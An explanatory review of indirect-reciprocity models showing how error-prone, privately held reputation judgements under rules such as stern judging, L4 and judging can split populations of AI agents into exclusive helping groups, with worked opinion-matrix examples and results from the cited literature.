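# Error-prone reputation judgements and the splitting of cooperation among AI agents into exclusive groups

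## Cooperation through reputation when each agent judges for itself

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. A person who gives something up to help a stranger gets nothing back from that stranger, but other people who saw the help or heard about it become more willing to help that person. Biologists and economists have used the idea since the 1980s to explain why people cooperate with others they will probably never meet again. It is also relevant to AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf and increasingly have to deal with one another.

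Suppose that a few hundred such agents, belonging to different companies, ask one another for small services, such as checking a calculation, passing on a document or lending spare computing time. No central body records who helped whom. Each agent keeps its own log, which has gaps and a few wrong entries, and uses only that log to decide whose requests to serve. Will the agents all end up serving one another, or will they split into closed groups that serve only their own members, even though nobody planned the groups and no agent is a free rider?

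Most of the theory does not quite fit agents that judge for themselves. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that gossip, points out that the classic models often assume centralised monitoring, which limits what we can learn from them about decentralised systems. A smaller body of work in which every individual keeps its own opinions is the better guide here.

### The donation game

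Nearly all of these models use the same simple game. In each round, two agents are picked at random, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. If it refuses, neither gains or loses anything. Other agents, the observers, see what the donor did and revise their opinion of it. They don't revise their opinion of the recipient, since the recipient did nothing.

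With *b* = 10 and *c* = 5, a population gains 5 every round if everyone helps and nothing if nobody does. But in any single round, the donor does better by refusing. Reputation can change that, because donors in these models usually help recipients they rate good and refuse those they rate bad. Such donors are known as discriminators.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculated how much a good reputation is worth among discriminators when everyone shares the same opinions. If a donor's new reputation depends only on the act and on the recipient's reputation, a good reputation is worth exactly *b* more than a bad one. A reputation lasts until its owner next acts as a donor. Turns as donor and as recipient are equally likely, so a reputation covers one turn as recipient on average, in which a good agent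 receives *b* and a bad agent receives nothing. Helping costs *c* now and earns *b* later, which is a net gain because *b* is greater than *c*.

### Why observers must tell refusals apart

That calculation assumes that observers reward the right acts. An observer uses an assessment rule to turn what it saw into a good or bad opinion of the donor. The table lists the five rules that matter for what follows. In the table, a recipient is "good" or "bad" if the observer itself rated it that way before the round.

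| Assessment rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing (L3) | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging (L6, also "Kandori") | good | bad | bad | good |
| Judging (L8) | good | bad | bad | good if the donor was good before, otherwise bad |
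| L4 | good | bad | good if the donor was good before, otherwise bad | good |

The rules differ only in how they judge dealings with bad recipients, and image scoring treats refusing a bad recipient the same as refusing a good one. Suppose agent D never helps anyone. Agent A knows this and refuses to help D. Such refusals keep free riders from living off the others, but an observer that uses image scoring marks A as bad. Agent B then refuses A because of that mark, and B's reputation suffers too. A could have protected its reputation by helping D, but D would then have benefited without helping anyone. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), who introduced image scoring, already noted in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* that a discriminator lowers its own score by refusing low scorers.

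The stability test of Glynatsi and colleagues shows how serious this is. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a few agents with another strategy cannot earn more than the residents, so that they do not spread. Let observers reach the wrong verdict with probability μ. Helping a good recipient, as against refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good name from μ to 1 − μ, so helping is the better choice if

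(1 − 2μ)*b* > *c*.

Under image scoring, helping a *bad* recipient raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by just as much as helping a good one. Refusing bad recipients is therefore the better choice only if (1 − 2μ)*b* < *c*, which contradicts the condition for helping good recipients. Whenever helping good recipients is the better choice, so is helping bad ones, and discrimination breaks down. Under simple standing, the donor's reputation is safe whether it helps or refuses a bad recipient, so it may as well refuse and avoid the cost. Under stern judging, refusing a bad recipient both avoids the cost and earns a good reputation.

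Another solution is to let agents choose their own partners. Earlier models assigned each individual a recipient, but Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, let individuals choose whom in their group to help, if anyone. An individual could then avoid a defector without being seen to refuse one. Image scoring, which had produced cycles of cooperation and defection under random pairing, produced almost maximal cooperation under partner choice. An AI agent that receives requests cannot always avoid defectors this way, because others may see whether it answers.

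### From image scoring to stern judging

Economists studied the problem before most biologists did. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that self-interested agents who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation, because cheating one agent brings sanctions from others. A few years earlier, Robert Sugden had proposed "standing", a rule that excuses justified refusals to cooperate.

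Nowak and Sigmund's simulations suggested that cooperation through reputation might need little interaction. They took 100 players with various thresholds for helping and drew 125 random pairs per generation, so each player took part in 2.5 interactions on average. After 166 generations, every player used the same discriminating strategy. With mutation, this did not last. Unconditional helpers drifted in among the discriminators, defectors exploited the unconditional helpers, discriminators beat the defectors, and the cycle started again. According to *A tale of two defectors*, errors also prevent image scoring from sustaining indirect reciprocity, whereas indirect reciprocity based on standing is evolutionarily stable.

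Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then searched the possibilities systematically by pairing 16 rules of action with 256 assessment rules, as Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) recount in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. Only eight of the 4,096 combinations both kept cooperation high and were evolutionarily stable. These are the "leading eight", L1 to L8, which include every rule in the table except image scoring. Glynatsi and colleagues list four properties that all eight share. Good donors help good recipients and stay good. Refusing a good recipient makes a donor bad. A good donor can refuse a bad recipient without harming its reputation, and a bad donor can regain a good reputation by helping a good recipient.

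Stern judging got its name and much of its standing in the field from Pacheco, Santos and Chalub's *Stern-Judging* (2006). They simulated 64 tribes of 64 members, each tribe under a single assessment rule. When tribes came into conflict, the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's. Stern judging was the most successful rule whatever form the conflicts took. They attributed this to its lack of ambiguity, because every encounter has one good move and one bad one, and a single good move restores a lost reputation. Twenty years later, Peña and colleagues examined 1,048,576 combinations over a much wider range of games. A cluster of 1,024 was both highly cooperative and highly stable, and it included only two of the leading eight, L2 and stern judging.

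Taken alone, this literature gives designers good reason to build stern judging into every agent, but all of these searches assumed shared opinions. In the tribes that Pacheco and colleagues simulated, one witness judged each act and the whole tribe then learned the verdict without error. Peña and colleagues made much the same assumption.

### One shared list or a table of opinions

Indirect reciprocity builds on what *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* calls a group's "collective memories". In models of public assessment, these memories are literally shared. Everyone holds the same opinion of each agent, so a single list of reputations is enough to record them. Under private assessment, each observer forms its own opinions, so a matrix is needed to record who holds which opinion of whom, as *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy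 and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) explains.

Here is an opinion matrix for four agents, where +1 means good and −1 means bad. Each row holds one agent's opinions, and each column holds all four agents' opinions of one agent, including its opinion of itself.

| Observer | of A | of B | of C | of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
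| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Under public assessment the rows would be identical, but here C alone rates B bad. Suppose A is the donor and B the recipient. A rates B good and helps. Under stern judging, observers that rate B good will rate A good, but C will rate A bad for helping an agent that C rates bad. The disagreement about B has led to a disagreement about A as well, even though C saw the act and applied the rule correctly in this round.

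If C had used image scoring, simple standing or L4, it would have marked A good, because none of these rules takes away a donor's good reputation for helping a bad recipient. An observer has to consider the recipient's reputation to excuse justified refusals, but doing so can also cause one disagreement to lead to another.

Public and private assessment are the ends of a range. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, placed several existing models along it. At the private end, a single observer sees each act, and opinions are statistically independent. If several observers can see the same act, their opinions become correlated. Gossip has a similar effect, and with unlimited gossip the model becomes one of public assessment. Murase and Hilbe also note that stern judging often ranks first in public models but is highly inefficient in most private ones.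 Oishi, Shimada and Ito (2012), in *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity*, proved that stern judging can even split a population in two.

### Where the disagreements come from

Papers in this field often write simply of "noise", but the word covers different faults, and they do different things to the matrix.

An assessment error is a wrong judgement by one observer. For example, A helps B and everyone marks A good except C, whose software misreads the log entry and marks A bad, so one cell of the matrix is wrong. In most models, each observer errs independently of the others. The error probability varies widely between papers. Pacheco and colleagues used 0.001, while Fujimoto and Ohtsuki ran simulations at 0.1.

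In an implementation error, an agent's action differs from the one it intended. For example, A tries to help B, but the connection drops and every observer sees a refusal. Observers who rate B good then all rate A bad. This is unfair to A, but the error alone creates no disagreement among observers who agreed about B. Isagozawa, Shirakura and Tanabe (2016), in *Instability of group formation through indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, model implementation errors only as intended help that never arrives. In the model of Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, a donor can also help by accident.

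An agent that misses an interaction keeps its old opinion. If D is offline when A refuses B, for example, D's rating of A stays the same. This does no harm unless A's conduct has changed, in which case D's rating is out of date while the others' are current. Isagozawa and colleagues write *q* for the share of the population that sees each interaction. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, call the same fault incomplete observation.

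Nowak and Sigmund found in 1998 that cooperation can fail when agents know too little about each other's reputations. In their analytic model, cooperation can be stable only if the probability of knowing another agent's reputation exceeds *c*/*b*. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 5, that means knowing the reputations of more than half of the agents one meets. They also simulated private scores, with about ten onlookers seeing each act regardless of population size. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20 on average over time, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Ten onlookers are a smaller share of a larger population, which matters for AI agents because their numbers can grow far faster than anyone's records of them.

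Even without these faults, agents can disagree because they start out with different opinions or apply different assessment rules to the same act. Most of the models assume that all agents use the same rule, which may not be true of agents from different companies.

### Everyone rated good, exclusive groups, or no pattern

Over a long run, the opinion matrix can end up in very different states. The next table shows three of them for four agents. Each cell lists one observer's opinions of A, B, C and D, in that order.

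| Observer | Everyone rated good | Exclusive groups | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + + + + | + + − − | + + + − |
| B | + + + + | + + − − | + + − + |
| C | + + + + | − − + + | + − + + |
| D | + + + + | − − + + | − + + + |

When everyone rates everyone good, everyone helps whoever asks. Bae, Shimada and Baek (2024) call this state "paradise" in *Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs*. In the middle column, A and B form an opinion group because they hold the same opinion of everyone, and C and D form another. Each pair is also an exclusive group, because its members help each other and refuse everyone else. The agents in the right-hand column can't be divided into exclusive groups, because A helps both B and C, who refuse each other.

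A measure called agreement quantifies the difference. For two observers, it is the product of their opinions of an agent, averaged over all the agents judged. It equals +1 if the two always hold the same opinion and −1 if they always hold opposite ones. When everyone rates everyone good, every pair of observers scores +1. The same is true when everyone rates everyone bad, so one also has to check the share of good opinions. With two exclusive groups, pairs from the same group score +1 and pairs from different groups score −1. In the right-hand column, every pair scores 0.

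Averages can hide a split into groups. In a population of 100 divided into two groups of 50, each agent helps 49 of the other 99. Agents would also help about half of the others if a coin toss decided every opinion. Agreement averaged over all pairs is near zero in both populations; in the divided one, the +1s for pairs within a group cancel the −1s for pairs across groups. Distinguishing the two populations therefore requires examining agreement pair by pair, not just the overall rate of helping or average agreement.

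Suppose the population splits into exclusive groups of 80 and 20 agents. An agent in the larger group gets help from 79 others, and an identical agent in the smaller group gets it from 19. A company with an agent in the smaller group could inspect its conduct and find no fault, because it behaves just as the favoured agents do. When opinions have no pattern, any agent may be refused help, and the incentive to help weakens. If half of the observers rate a recipient good and half rate it bad, then under stern judging half of them will approve of the donor whether it helps or refuses. Helping no longer improves the donor's reputation, and an agent that stops helping saves *c* every time. Better logs are an obvious thing to try against this kind of disagreement, but they may not prevent exclusive groups, since the groups that Oishi and colleagues found formed among agents that saw every act and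 recorded it correctly.

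## How stern judging divides a population without any error

Earlier models of favouritism within groups started from groups that already existed. Oishi and colleagues wanted to know whether groups could form by themselves, so they gave their agents no labels to tell one another apart. All the agents are discriminators and use the same assessment rule. Everyone sees every act and judges it without error, and intended help always arrives. The agents differ only in their initial opinions. Each agent's opinion of every agent, including itself, is independently good with probability *p* and bad with probability 1 − *p*. Under stern judging, a large population that starts like this splits into two exclusive groups.

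### Judging as multiplication

If +1 also stands for help and −1 for a refusal, stern judging becomes a single multiplication:

new opinion of the donor = observer's opinion of the recipient × the donor's act.

An observer that rates the recipient bad and sees a refusal, for example, gets (−1) × (−1) = +1 and rates the donor good. Discriminators help exactly those they rate good, so the act always equals the donor's own opinion of the recipient. Le, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling sternness in judging a good person who helps the bad*, accordingly write the rule as

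σ′(o, d) = σ(o, r) × σ(d, r),

where o, d and r are the observer, the donor and the recipient, σ(o, r) is the observer's opinion of the recipient, and the prime marks the opinion after the round.

Since everyone sees the same act, all observers multiply their opinion of the recipient by the same number to get their new opinion of the donor. If the donor helps, that number is +1, and the column of opinions about the donor in the opinion matrix becomes a copy of the recipient's column. If the donor refuses, the number is −1, and the donor's column becomes the recipient's with every sign reversed. The old opinions of the donor do not affect the result, and no other column changes.

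Two observers will therefore agree about the donor after the round if and only if they agree about the recipient, whether the donor helped or refused.

### Four agents and three rounds

The next table shows how four agents with mixed opinions split into two groups. Each cell lists one observer's opinions of A, B, C and D, in that order.

| Observer | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
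|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + − + + | + − + + | + − + + | + − + − |
| B | + + + − | − + + − | − + − − | − + − + |
| C | − − + + | + − + + | + − + + | + − + − |
| D | − + − + | − + − + | − + − + | − + − + |

In round 1, A is the donor and B is the recipient. A rates B bad and refuses to help. C also rates B bad, so it approves of the refusal and changes its rating of A from bad to good. B and D both rate B good, so they rate A bad.

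In round 2, C is the donor and A the recipient. C now rates A good and helps. A rates C good for this, but B and D rate A bad, so they rate C bad for helping. B had rated C good until then.

In round 3, D is the donor and C the recipient. D rates C bad and refuses to donate. B rates D good, while A and C rate D bad.

A and C now help each other and refuse B and D, who likewise help only each other. Further rounds change nothing. For instance, if A refuses B again, A's column becomes the opposite of B's, which it already is.

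The groups match the agents' initial opinions about B. A and C rated B bad and ended up in one group, while B and D rated B good and ended up in the other. No other initial opinion affected the split. B and D are in the same group even though they disagreed about everyone except B, and A and B are opponents even though they agreed about two of the four agents. If B, C and D had each taken a turn as donor to A, the initial opinions about A would have determined the groups, with A and B in one and C and D in the other. If A, B and D had all met C instead, D would have ended up alone.

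### Why only one division survives

Each column divides the population into agents that rate someone good and agents that rate the same agent bad. A hundred agents can start with a hundred different divisions. In each round, the recipient's division replaces the donor's, because the donor's new column is either a copy or a mirror image of the recipient's, and both divide the observers in the same way. No round creates a new division, so a division disappears permanently once the last column that follows it has changed. A run of rounds in which one agent is always the recipient and each of the others takes a turn as donor would leave only one division. Random pairing must eventually produce such a run, although the divisions usually disappear more gradually. Once only one division remains, any two agents agree about everyone or about nobody.

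The process takes time and requires agents to see nearly everything. Oishi, Miyano and colleagues (2021), in *Balanced-imbalanced transitions in indirect reciprocity dynamics on networks*, let agents observe only their neighbours in a random network. In nearly complete networks, the number of rounds needed grew with the square of the number of agents. With 100 agents, opinions settled quickly when more than 99% or fewer than 1% of pairs had a link, but kept changing in between.

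Each group also comes to think well of its own members, because a donor under stern judging always approves of its own act. Its opinion of itself after the round is σ(d, r) × σ(d, r), which is +1 whether it helped or refused. Agents that share its opinion of the recipient also approve, and once the groups have formed, those agents are the members of its own group. After one turn as a donor, an agent is therefore rated good by its group and stays good. The other group holds the opposite opinion of everyone, so it rates the agent bad. As a result, each group helps its own members and refuses to help the other group's.

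### Group sizes and the share of help

The surviving division is between the agents who initially rated one particular agent good and those who rated it bad. Each observer rated that agent good with probability *p*, so about *pN* of the *N* agents end up on one side and (1 − *p*)*N* on the other. If *p* = 0.7, a population of 100 splits into groups of about 70 and 30.

The exact sizes of the two groups vary by chance. Bae and colleagues ran error-free simulations from random starts and found that the difference in size, as a share of the population, shrank in proportion to 1/√*N*, as the difference between heads and tails does in a long series of coin tosses. At *p* = 0.5, the difference averages about 8 in a population of 100 and about 80 in a population of 10,000.

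A meeting ends in help if the donor and the recipient belong to the same group. Both are in the group of size *pN* with probability *p*², and both are in the other with probability (1 − *p*)². In a large population, the share of meetings that end in help is therefore

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

At the start, by contrast, the share is simply *p*, because donors rate that share of recipients good.

| Initial chance of a good opinion (*p*) | Groups in a population of 100 | Share of help at the start | Share of help after the split |
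|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 and 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 70 and 30 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 50 and 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 70 and 30 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

Stern judging makes a fairly trusting population less cooperative than it was before judging began, and a distrustful one more cooperative. The rate of helping never settles below one half.

Members of the larger group do better. At *p* = 0.7, with *b* = 10 and *c* = 5, their average payoff from one turn in each role is 3.5, compared with 1.5 in the smaller group and 5 in a population where everyone helps. Whether discriminators can withstand free riders despite these lower payoffs depends on *p* and on the ratio of *b* to *c*.

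### The other fifteen rules

Stern judging is one of 16 rules that Oishi and colleagues examined. These are all the rules in which the verdict depends only on the donor's act and the observer's opinion of the recipient. Two acts and two opinions make four situations, and a rule assigns "good" or "bad" to each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 rules. L4 and judging are not among them, because observers using those rules also consider the donor's earlier reputation.

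The analysis covers each rule combined with four kinds of donor. Donors that always help or never help produce an obvious result under any rule. The other two kinds are discriminators, which help only those they rate good, and contrary donors, which help only those they rate bad. Only two of the 32 combinations end with more than one exclusive group, and both use stern judging. With contrary donors, the members of each group rate one another bad and therefore help one another.

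Under 12 of the 16 rules, at least one act earns the same verdict whatever the observer thinks of the recipient, which removes any disagreement about the donor. Under image scoring, both acts have this effect, so everyone agrees about an agent once it has acted, and all the rows of the matrix are identical once every agent has acted. From then on, a donor either helps a good recipient and becomes good or refuses a bad one and becomes bad. One of the two reputations spreads by chance until everyone helps everyone or nobody helps anyone.

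Under simple standing, only help earns the same verdict from everyone. Observers who disagree about a recipient can still end up disagreeing about a donor who refuses to help it. But all observers rate a donor good for helping, and chance eventually brings enough acts of help for everyone to agree about everyone. Disagreement can't return after that. Discriminators then refuse only recipients that everybody rates bad, which simple standing allows, so everyone rates each agent good once it acts, and in the end everyone helps everyone. This outcome depends on everyone seeing each act, because disagreement about a donor can survive if an observer misses the help.

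Under the remaining four rules, neither act removes disagreement. All four produce two opinion groups of sizes *pN* and (1 − *p*)*N*, but how discriminators treat each other differs greatly between the rules.

| How observers judge the donor | What the two opinion groups do |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | Each helps only its own members |
| The opposite of stern judging | Each helps only the other group's members |
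| Same as their opinion of the recipient, whatever the act | One helps everyone, the other helps nobody |
| Opposite of their opinion of the recipient, whatever the act | Each helps about half of all agents, and the other group refuses that half |

Exclusive groups therefore form only when disagreement passes from agent to agent and each agent approves of those who treat others as it would have.

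### The enemy of my enemy

Social psychologists described this end state long before anyone simulated it. In 1946 Fritz Heider proposed that people feel tension when, for example, two of their friends are enemies. Cartwright and Harary (1956) formalized the idea in *Structural Balance*. They represented friendly relations as positive lines between points and hostile relations as negative ones, and called a network balanced if every closed loop contains an even number of negative lines. Three people are balanced if they are all friends, or if two are friends and the third is an enemy of both. Their structure theorem states that a network is balanced exactly when its members can be divided into two sets, one of which may be empty, with only positive lines inside each set and only negative lines between them.

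Under stern judging, an observer's opinion of a donor stays the same only if σ(o, d) equals σ(o, r) × σ(d, r). The product of the three opinions is then +1, which makes the triangle balanced. Bae and colleagues proved that opinions under stern judging stop changing exactly when the whole network is balanced. An observer that approves of a donor for refusing a bad recipient treats the enemy of its enemy as a friend, and one that condemns a donor for helping a bad recipient treats the friend of its enemy as an enemy.

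This is also why there are never three groups. Members of two different groups would both be enemies of the third, and enemies of a common enemy have to be friends under stern judging. Judging (L8) lacks this requirement because a bad donor that refuses a bad recipient stays bad. Bae, Shimada and Baek (2025) show in *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* that Judging allows any number of groups.

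Diaz-Diaz, Candellone and colleagues (2025), in *Signed Networks*, warn against equating Heider's theory with structural balance. Heider's theory concerns the tension one person feels, while structural balance is a property of a whole network. Only structural balance applies here, because the agents in these models feel no tension and don't aim to sort out their friends and enemies. They judge one act at a time, and the network becomes balanced as a by-product.

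A model with a different mechanism gives a similar result. *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) simulates agents that ask others about a possible partner and weigh each answer by their own relationship with the informant, so a bad word from an enemy counts in the partner's favour. Populations of 10 to 120 agents ended up in two groups in 93% of runs and in a single group in the other 7%. Agents that consulted only their friends formed many smaller communities instead. This fits the contrast between stern judging and judging, since in both models more than two groups can form once the enemy of an enemy no longer counts as a friend.

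### Disagreement rather than distrust

A population in which everyone rates everyone good is also balanced, with the second group empty. Under stern judging, agents usually do not reach this state because they disagree at the start. If they all begin by rating everyone good, every column contains only plus signs, and copying a column cannot introduce a minus.

The agents also end up rating everyone good if they all begin by rating everyone bad, themselves included. Universal distrust therefore does no lasting harm here, unlike a modest amount of disagreement. The first donor refuses a recipient that everybody rates bad, so everybody now rates that donor good. The next donor either refuses another bad recipient or helps the first donor, and everybody rates it good as well. Once each agent has had one turn as a donor, everybody rates all of them good.

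Very little disagreement is enough to divide a large population. Everyone ends up rated good only if the surviving division puts all the agents on one side, which happens only if the agent whose initial opinions produced it held the same opinion of everyone. The probability of this is *p*ᴺ + (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* = 0.9, it is about 35% for ten agents but only about 1 in 38,000 for a hundred.

Among AI agents, a shared starting point would prevent such a split. If every company programmed its agents to rate unknown agents good, *p* would be 1 and the population would stay united, at least until one misjudged an act.

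## How a single misjudgement moves members between groups

Even in a population that starts out united, some agent will eventually record a wrong opinion. In their 2024 paper, Bae and colleagues analysed the case where these errors are so rare that all opinions settle before the next one occurs. Most errors disappear, but occasionally one leaves the agent that made it in a different group. Over a long time, these moves split the united population.

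### From a wrong entry to a change of side

Suppose A, B, C and D all rate one another good and use stern judging. B helps someone, but A's software misreads the log and marks B bad. The table shows one possible course of events, with each cell listing one observer's opinions of A, B, C and D, in that order.

| Observer | After the error | After A refuses B | After C refuses A | After D refuses A |
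|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + − + + | + − + + | + − − + | + − − − |
| B | + + + + | − + + + | − + + + | − + + + |
| C | + + + + | − + + + | − + + + | − + + + |
| D | + + + + | − + + + | − + + + | − + + + |

A mistakenly records B as bad, so it refuses B and considers the refusal justified. The other three rate B good, so they mark A bad. C then refuses A, and B and D approve. A still rates itself good, so it marks C bad, and it does the same to D when D refuses it. From then on, A and the other three refuse each other, and further rounds change nothing. Apart from A's one recording error, all four agents apply the rule correctly.

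The agents could have repaired the damage at several points before D's refusal made the break final. If B had helped C straight after the error, A would have seen B help an agent it rated good and corrected its rating of B. After refusing B, A could have regained everyone's good opinion by helping C or D. After C's refusal, A could still have restored its reputation by helping D, and B and C could have regained A's good opinion in the same way.

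### Why only the agent that erred can move

Once opinions have settled under stern judging, all the columns of the opinion matrix divide the agents in the same way. An assessment error changes one entry in one column, so that column now divides the agents differently, with the erring agent on the other side. Later rounds only copy divisions from recipients to donors, so one of the two divisions must eventually disappear. The agents have repaired the error if the new division disappears, but if the old one does, only the agent that erred has changed sides. Bae and colleagues proved the same result by tracing every possible sequence of events after an error.

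The copying also determines the probability that an error moves the agent that made it. Donors and recipients meet at random, so each round is as likely to increase the number of columns with the new division as to reduce it. Each of the *N* columns therefore has the same chance of being the source of the division that survives. Only one column has the new division at first, so the probability of a move is 1/*N*. Bae and colleagues derived this figure in their 2025 paper for a population in which everyone rates everyone good.

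In a population of 100, the agents repair 99 errors out of 100. If all the agents start in one group, about nine will be in the other group after 1,000 errors, and nearly a third after 5,000. If agents misjudge one act in a million, 5,000 errors take 50 million rounds. People would never complete that many rounds, but software agents that completed a thousand a second would do so in about 14 hours.

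### Why harmony is rare in the long run

The drift between divisions has no preferred direction. If we take any sequence of rounds under stern judging and reverse every opinion that A holds of the others and every opinion that they hold of A, but keep A's good opinion of itself, we get another possible sequence. This is because the observer, the donor and the recipient each appear in exactly two of the three terms of σ′(o, d) = σ(o, r) × σ(d, r), and reversing two signs leaves the equation true.

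Applying this reversal to the table above produces a reconciliation. A starts out alone and wrongly marks B good. A helps B, so everyone now rates A good. C and D then help A, and everyone rates everyone good. The same pairs meet in the same order as in the break, so the two outcomes are exactly as likely.

Every change of side has a mirror image of this kind, so moves between two neighbouring divisions are equally likely in both directions. In the long run, the population therefore spends equal time in each division. Bae and colleagues proved this for the limit of very rare errors. There are 2ᴺ⁻¹ divisions, including the united state, because each of the N agents can be on either of two sides and swapping the sides makes no difference.

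With ten agents, there are 512 divisions:

| Group sizes | Number of divisions | Share of time in the long run | Share of meetings that end in help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 2.0% | 80% |
| 8 and 2 | 45 | 8.8% | 64% |
| 7 and 3 | 120 | 23.4% | 53% |
| 6 and 4 | 210 | 41.0% | 47% |
| 5 and 5 | 126 | 24.6% | 44% |

A population of ten agents is united 0.2% of the time and split 5–5 or 6–4 about 66% of the time. This happens without anything driving the agents apart, because the united state is as common as any particular split and there are far more possible splits. With 100 agents, there are about 6 × 10²⁹. Le and colleagues compare this to coin tosses, where every exact sequence is equally likely but most contain roughly as many heads as tails. In the long run, any two agents are on the same side half of the time, whether the population starts with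 90% good opinions or 50%.

An observer under stern judging bases its verdict on a single interaction, so a united majority doesn't influence it. In some other models of balance, agents consult all their common acquaintances before revising an opinion. Bae and colleagues point out that peer pressure in these models corrects a lone mistake, and a united population tends to stay united.

### Why L4 reunites large populations

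L4 differs from stern judging only in that a good donor stays good after helping a bad recipient. Once a population has settled into groups, this difference never applies, because no agent helps anyone its own group rates bad. Yet large populations under L4 almost always end up with everyone rating everyone good.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) explain in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* that observers who disagree about a recipient can still agree about a good donor that helps it, so the error does not spread.

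The same verdict makes it hard to leave a large group. Suppose all the others have come to rate A bad, and A rates five of them bad in return. Let X be one of those five and Y an agent that A still rates good. If X helps Y, A marks X good. Under stern judging, A also marks Y bad if Y helps X. The two meetings are equally likely, so their effects on A's opinions cancel out on average. Under L4, A doesn't mark Y bad for helping X. Y can then lose A's good opinion only by refusing A, while any of the five can regain it by helping Y. A is therefore five times as likely to drop a bad opinion as to add one. The more agents A rates bad, the more strongly it is drawn back towards the group, and it leaves permanently only if it comes to rate all of them bad.

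Bae and colleagues compared two probabilities: that a lone agent rejoins the others after mistaking one of them for good, and that an error in a united population leaves one agent alone. The first is 15 times the second with four agents, 82 times with five and 517 times with six. The ratio is at least (*N* − 2)!, which is 40,320 for ten agents. Very small populations benefit less. Four agents that misjudge one act in 10,000 are united 61% of the time under L4, though this is still well above the 12.5% under stern judging.

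L4 can also end a division between two larger groups after a single error:

1. A mistakes B, a member of the other group, for good.
2. B's friends help B, and A marks each of them good for it.
3. A helps one of these friends, so the other group now rates A good. Under stern judging, A's old friends would mark it bad for this, and A would have changed sides. Under L4, A was good in their eyes and stays good.
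4. Everyone now rates A good, so anyone in either group who helps A earns a good reputation with everybody.

One error can thus unite a divided population, but in a united population one error can separate at most one agent.

Bae and colleagues simulated populations of various sizes, starting with random opinions and without errors. Under L4, populations of more than about ten agents nearly always ended up united. Bae and colleagues also use a lower bound to argue that very large populations, even if already divided, should be united nearly all of the time in the long run. The chance that an error reunites two equal groups may shrink exponentially as the population grows, but the chance that a united population loses a member shrinks even faster. The argument does not establish how soon a divided population would unite.

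The verdict on helping a bad recipient is also decisive when opinions come in degrees. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, let reputations and help take any value between 0 and 1 and studied small departures from perfect reputations. In their analysis, such disagreements persist under the four leading-eight rules that condemn a good donor for helping a bad recipient, which include stern judging and judging. The other four, including L4, are borderline cases in the calculation. When Lee and colleagues simulated one of them, simple standing, reputations recovered, but slowly.

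### Many groups under judging

Under judging (L8), a bad donor that refuses a bad recipient stays bad, so the enemy of an enemy need not become a friend. Structural balance requires the enemy of an enemy to be a friend, but weak structural balance drops this requirement. It forbids only triangles with two friendly relations and one hostile relation, so three agents may all be enemies. A weakly balanced network can therefore consist of any number of mutually hostile groups. Bae and colleagues proved that opinions under judging stop changing exactly when the network is weakly balanced.

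Under stern judging, an agent that falls out with one group ends up in the other, because that group approves when its enemies refuse to cooperate with each other. Under shunning, outsiders keep their bad opinion of the agent, so it can end up alone. As under stern judging, only the agent that made the error can move, but shunning allows three kinds of move.

| Move | Error that starts it | Result | Probability after the error |
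|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting off | A member of a group of size *m* marks a friend bad | It forms a group of its own | 1/*m* |
| Splitting off | A member of a group of size *m* marks an outsider good | It forms a group of its own | About 1/*m* if *m* is around ten or more |
| Merging | A lone agent marks a member of a group of size *n* good | It joins that group | 1/(*n* + 1) |
| Migration | A member of one group marks a member of another good | It moves to the other group | Depends on both group sizes |

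An agent can change groups after it helps an outsider it has mistaken for good. The outsider's group then rates the agent good and starts helping it, while the agent's old group stops helping it because it helped an enemy.

The probability 1/*m* arises for the same reason as 1/*N* under stern judging. Meetings with outsiders neither repair nor spread a quarrel inside the group, so only the *m* columns of its members matter, and one of them contains the error. Large groups are much more durable than small ones because a member that misjudges a friend leaves a group of two half the time, but a group of 50 only one time in 50.

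Bae and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of two billion attempted moves each. One giant group emerged, with smaller ones around it, regardless of the initial share of good opinions. Their simplest estimate of the giant group's size ignores every other group with more than one member. Under this assumption, if there are *N* agents in total, about one error in *N* makes an agent split off from the giant group, whatever that group's size. Lone agents disappear mainly by pairing up, at a rate of *s*²/*N*² per error if there are *s* of them. The two rates balance at *s* = √*N*, which would leave ten agents out of 100 outside the giant group.

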